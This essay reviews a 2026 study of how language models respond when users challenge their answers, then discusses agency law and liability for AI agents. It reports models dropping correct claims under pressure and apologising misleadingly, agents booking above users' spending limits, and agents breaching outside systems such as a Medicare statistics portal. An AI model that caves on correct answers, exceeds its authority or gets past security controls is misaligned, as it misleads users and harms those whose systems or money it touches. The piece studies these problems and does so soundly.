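These studies mostly recorded whether a model kept its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) also recorded how the model treated the user and whom it presented as the authority. Its 210 questions covered health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each of 14 models answered every question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer.

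The challenges came in six types. The user could deny the claim, question the evidence for it, question the model's competence, or object that the answer contradicted established knowledge. For advice, the user could also deny that the model had the right to give it, or warn that it could cause harm. Each type had a mild, a medium and a strong version, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Not every type suited every question, which left 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 responses. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, coded each response on four points.

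| What the coding covered | Results across all responses |
|---|---|
| What happened to the claim | Kept 65.0%, softened 18.4%, dropped 15.1%, replaced 1.5% |
| Whom the model presented as the authority | Itself 75.0%, the user or an outside source 25.0% |
| How it treated the user | Accommodating 85.1%, neutral 12.6%, pushed back 2.3% |
| What support it gave | Reasoning 55.9%, a named source 12.0%, a bare assertion or vague appeal to authority 32.1% |

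The typical response was agreeable in tone but kept the original claim. About a third of responses contained an apology, and 58.7% of those kept the claim, compared with 68.1% of responses without one. A user who takes an apology as a correction will therefore often be mistaken. When a user doubted that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, one model said "You are right!", repeated that it fell in 1989 and apologised for the error. Apologies became more common as the challenges got stronger, rising from 22.5% to 42.4% of responses.

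Models pointed to someone else as the authority in 28.3% of advice responses, but only 5.7% of responses about facts and 3.0% of explanations. The rate was 57.3% for health advice, 49.4% for legal advice and 32.7% for financial advice, but only about 14% for politics and religion. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the rate depends less on the stakes than on whether there is an obvious professional to recommend.

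A referral to a professional can be helpful or evasive. One user asked a model about migraines that occurred three or four times a week, then warned that its advice could cause real harm. The model withdrew the advice and replied that attacks this frequent need a professional evaluation, which was probably better advice. Another user was a tenant whose landlord wouldn't return a deposit. If a model withdraws a useful list of steps because the tenant says the model isn't qualified, and only recommends a lawyer, the tenant may be worse off.

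The type of challenge had a fairly small effect on average. When giving advice, models kept their claims 9.4 percentage points more often than usual if the user questioned the evidence, and 6.7 points less often if the user denied their right to advise. The effect was much larger for some models. When the user called a fact false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 points more often than it did overall, while the small model DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25 points less often. Part of this may be due to the type of question, because only factual claims received that challenge.

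GPT-5.2 dropped a claim in only 0.8% of responses, while DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. Size and general capability don't explain the differences between models, since the small Qwen 2.5 7B was among the firmest and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the most capable group, was among the least firm. Models from Chinese developers kept their claims in 75.8% of responses and those from US developers in 57.8%, but the two groups also differ in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence that a developer's country matters.

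Holding firm is good only when the claim is true. Alnasser and colleagues used two more recent models to check all 980 initial answers to the factual questions, and these models rated about 96% as correct. A manual check of 50 answers supported this. A model that often dropped its factual claims must have been giving up mostly correct ones. A model that dropped very few could have dropped only its errors, but the published rates don't show whether it did. Advice and explanations had no single right answer to check against, so the study can't show whether a model was right to hold firm on them.

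The coding of what happened to each claim is also uncertain. Llama's coding matched a human expert's in 70.9% of 320 sampled responses, which is 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was similar, at 0.54, and they differed mostly over whether a claim had been kept or softened. The finding that models kept 65% of claims is therefore less certain than the broader finding that they dropped or replaced about one in six.

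Alnasser and colleagues' simulated users also objected to every answer, right or wrong, and gave no specific reason. These objections gave no information about whether an answer was correct, so the best response to a factual challenge was nearly always to keep the claim. Real users object more selectively and can say what they have noticed. A model that ignored their objections as readily as it should ignore the simulated ones would miss some of its own mistakes. Real users can also keep arguing, while the simulated ones objected only once. Other researchers found in 2025 that models change their positions and become less accurate when users keep pushing back over several turns.

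## When an AI agent acts on someone's behalf

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can object before she relies on it. An AI agent acting for her may already have paid for a flight by the time she learns which one it chose. Human representatives such as brokers and buyers pose the same problem, and the law of agency sets out who bears the loss when one of them exceeds their authority. Often the representative does, but an AI agent can't, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person.

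### How agency law divides responsibility

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, called the principal, under that person's control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, takes this definition from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US common law.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants, given what he has said and done. If a restaurant owner tells his buyer to spend up to $5,000 on chairs and she spends $4,800, he has to pay the supplier.

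*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. Suppose the owner has let his buyer order furniture in his name for years and has never mentioned a limit to the supplier. If she now orders $7,000 worth, the supplier can reasonably assume that she has permission, so the owner must pay. But the supplier's belief has to come from something the owner did, not just from the buyer's claim that she has permission.

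Even if she had neither kind of authority, the owner can accept the deal afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. He might do this by saying so or by putting the chairs in his dining room. He has to know the important facts when he accepts, and he can't keep the good parts of the deal and reject the rest.

The buyer also has a duty to stay within her authority. If the owner has to pay for the $7,000 order because she had apparent authority, he can claim his loss from her. If he doesn't have to pay and rejects the order, the supplier can usually claim from her instead, because she implied that she was allowed to place the order by placing it.

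### What carries over to software

The rules on apparent authority and ratification mostly concern what the principal and the outsider knew and did, so a court can apply them fairly easily when the representative is a program. The court may not need them, because a comment in the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it, so a user usually can't escape a purchase just because she never saw it.

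A human agent's duties are harder to apply to an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises three problems that Kolt identifies. Establishing what an AI agent knows or ought to know, and therefore what it should have disclosed, is difficult. The principal's instructions may leave the limits of the AI agent's discretion unclear. The AI agent may also fail to act in the principal's best interests, which would breach the duty of loyalty if the agent were human.

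The third problem may have a partial solution. A human travel agent who took secret commissions from an airline would normally have to hand them over to her client. If an AI agent favours airlines that pay the company running it, the company has the money, and a court could order the company to pay the user if the law gave it a human agent's duty of loyalty. But this doesn't help when the AI agent picks a bad flight and nobody profits.

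Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work for AI agents. Commissions and the threat of dismissal give people a reason to do what the principal wants, but they don't motivate software, which has no salary to lose. Monitoring is also difficult if an agent acts much faster than anyone can check.

### A fare above the limit

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book her a return flight for no more than $400. The agent accepts a non-refundable $560 fare, the airline issues the ticket, and she doesn't want to pay. Who bears the loss first will probably depend on what the airline could see and what she did next.

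| What happened | Who probably bears the loss first |
|---|---|
| The airline saw only her login and saved card | The user, because the booking looked like hers |
| The airline received a payment permission stating the $400 limit | The airline, because it could see that the agent had exceeded it |
| She learned the price and took the flight anyway | The user, because she accepted the deal |

In the first two rows, a human agent would owe someone $160 or more. When the agent is an AI, the user or the airline has to find a company to claim from instead, and neither may find it worth the trouble.

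The size of the claim is also uncertain. If a suitable $390 ticket was available, the agent's mistake cost the user $170. If no ticket under $400 was available and she would have stayed at home, the mistake might have cost her the whole $560.

The user may have to answer for her instructions and for the access she gave the agent. Her instruction, "no more than $400", was clear. If she had written "about $400, but I must be there by Friday", the agent's booking might have been within its authority. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left. The user also chose to save a card with no spending limit of its own.

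The company that runs the booking app, the deployer, probably bears the most responsibility. It could have written ordinary code to block any payment above $400, whatever the language model produced. If it advertised a spending limit but only passed her instruction to the model as text, she has a good argument that it misdescribed the product or was careless. The company will probably use its terms of service to limit what she can recover, but consumer law may override some of those terms.

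The model's developer knew nothing about this user or her spending limit, but it might still be liable to the deployer if it had promised that the model reliably obeyed such limits when its own tests showed otherwise. Its written rules requiring the model to respect users' decisions would not excuse it. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help the user much, since they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not an overpriced ticket.

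The airline has to show the price and the refund terms clearly. If it hid text on the page to steer AI agents towards more expensive fares, it could hardly claim to have relied on the booking in good faith.

How soon the agent tells her also matters, because US airlines generally have to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours for bookings made at least a week before departure. If the agent writes "Flight booked for $560, above your limit", she might be able to undo the mistake. If it writes only "Flight booked", she could miss the deadline, though it would also be harder to argue that she knowingly accepted the price.

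### What courts and legislators have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved a chatbot that belonged to the seller. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the same website said he couldn't. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

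He won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. As the Canadian law firm Lerners explains, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him inaccurate information, and that he relied on it and lost money. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), the tribunal also found his reliance reasonable and accepted that he wouldn't have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare.

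Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work, so calling the chatbot an agent would have helped Moffatt. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and the tribunal seems to have heard no evidence about who built the chatbot or how it worked. The result is still sensible, because Air Canada could correct the chatbot and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part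 of the website was less reliable than another. If the same principle makes people responsible for the software they use, the user with the $560 ticket is responsible for hers, which is a less comfortable result.

In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether anyone had discriminated. The alleged agent is the company, which has assets and can defend itself, so the case avoids the main difficulty with treating software as an agent.

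The other case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser could shop on Amazon for its users. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to show that its customers' permission did not amount to its own. Perplexity appealed. On the judge's reasoning, a user can authorise an agent to spend her money but not to use a site that has banned it.

California has barred a version of the argument that the tribunal rejected in *Moffatt*. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that others were at fault.

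Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law, which she wrote, "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted, which seems more accurate. The deployer of the booking agent can no longer argue that the agent chose the fare by itself. It may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice, which is a very similar claim when the system learns. This remaining argument resembles Matthias's case for a responsibility gap, and courts will have to decide how far to accept it. The law also doesn't specify how to divide the loss between a developer, a deployer and a user who were all partly at fault.

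### Who answered for the 2026 incidents

Several AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found in August that the law had no clear answer. The Australian case has the best documentation so far of who had to explain what, and when.

On 18 June, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent that was supposed to research spending on medicines reached non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was separate from patients' records. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government 30 days after that.

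It did so by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. So the government was responsible for some of the delay, though far less of it than OpenAI.

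Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he began by apologising and that chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This might justify a delay of a day or two, but not 30 days, because the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Kwon accepted that it should have done so. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

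Responsibility was easy to assign in this case because OpenAI had built the agent, was running it and had set its task. It was developer, deployer and principal at once, so there was no other company to blame. Even so, nobody could ask OpenAI for an explanation until it chose to volunteer one. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting such breaches was at their discretion, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

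Nobody has been charged. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. Some experts wanted a prosecution, but a lawyer explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to prove that whoever deployed it was at fault. Most serious crimes require intention or at least recklessness, and OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional.

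On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes one suggestion, an offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. Much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step, which is also the difficult question in a negligence claim.

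These changes are less certain than some headlines suggested. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) only recommends that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Head Topics adds that companies may get some protection from penalties if they report promptly. That would be reasonable, since a company that expects punishment for every breach it reports has a reason not to search its records thoroughly.

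Responsibility is less clear when a second company is involved. Meta attributed an intrusion during a test to its contractor's misconfiguration. That may be accurate, but it doesn't settle who should answer to the people affected. Meta chose the contractor and could check its work more easily than those people could, so Meta should at least have to explain what checks it made.

A panel in Washington discussed harder cases a week after the Sydney hearing. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* that existing law may be hard to apply when several parties have modified an open-source model or when no person intended the harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, still expected most claims to concern the company's conduct rather than the model.

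Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that this approach doesn't reach an agent with no owner, and argues for a credit system for AI. Such an agent would still have had a developer, whom AB 316 could cover. But if the developer released the model for free years earlier and strangers have altered it since, a victim may have great difficulty finding anyone to sue, let alone proving fault.

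### Tracing a chain of agents

Many proposals are meant to make it easier to find out who authorised what. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a 2024 framework by Alan Chan and colleagues that would give each agent an identification tag, monitor it in real time and log its activity. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed that an agent also carry a digital credential recording which user delegated a task to it and what it is allowed to do. With such a credential, the airline could have seen the $400 limit before accepting the booking.

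Approval points make the agent stop and ask before it acts. They are useful for a few important actions but impractical for every action. If a company's agents make 600 purchases a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes 20 hours a day, and staff will probably start approving everything. If the company requires approval only for purchases that are non-refundable and above the limit, there might be 15 a day, which would take half an hour to check.

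Even with these measures, it can be unclear who is responsible when agents pass tasks to other agents. Suppose a user gives a travel agent program $1,500 for a whole trip. It passes the flight, hotel and car bookings to three agents run by other companies and tells each that the budget is $1,500. They spend $700, $650 and $400. Each has stayed within the limit it received, but the trip costs $1,750.

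Identification tags would show which agents made the bookings, and the logs would show that the first agent never divided the budget. No single payment was large enough to need approval. Even with records good enough to find out exactly what went wrong, the user might not know which company owed her $250.

Under agency law, a person who acts as an agent and appoints a *subagent* to do part of the work is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The equivalent for software would be to make the company that deployed the first agent responsible to the user for what every agent in the chain does. That company could then try to recover what it paid from any other company whose agent caused the loss.

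This seems the best default, because the user dealt only with that company and it decided whether its agent could delegate. The company may not be able to control agents run by others, but it can refuse to deal with companies that won't accept a share of the losses, which the user can't realistically do. Small companies may find such agreements hard to negotiate, which may leave users with fewer agents to choose from.

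The deployer could also prevent this mistake by giving the agents a shared budget that falls with each booking. It would have $800 left after the flight and $150 after the hotel, so the $400 car booking would fail. A shared budget can't enforce a vaguer instruction such as "somewhere quiet", which the first agent might leave out when it briefs the hotel agent.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes one scholar's suggestion that the law should recognise programs as agents, and identify the principal by looking at who was involved, who supervised and who could directly control the agent's actions. In a chain of agents, these may be three different parties. The user set the task, the first company supervised it and the hotel company controlled the agent that booked the room, so the test may not settle which of them is the principal. The survey also points out that such proposals rely heavily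 on common law and exclude other legal systems, although a booking can involve companies in several countries.

*AI Agents and the Law* proposes using the principles of agency law to train AI agents, and doesn't advocate legal personhood for them. An agent that had learned to ask before exceeding its authority would cause fewer disputes, but somebody would still have to pay when it failed to ask. Under AB 316, no company in the chain could defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though each could still argue that another company was at fault.

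The Washington panel also considered mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, based partly on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Insurers could pay victims before anyone had worked out which agent was at fault. But careless companies would have little reason to improve unless the insurers then investigated and charged them more.

The user knows which app she used, but an organisation outside the chain may not know that an agent has acted on it. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI for this work and had not noticed the intrusion. A log that only the developer can read is of little use to such an organisation unless the developer has a duty to report what it finds. An identification tag would help only if the agent displayed it on arrival, and an agent that is getting around security controls may not.
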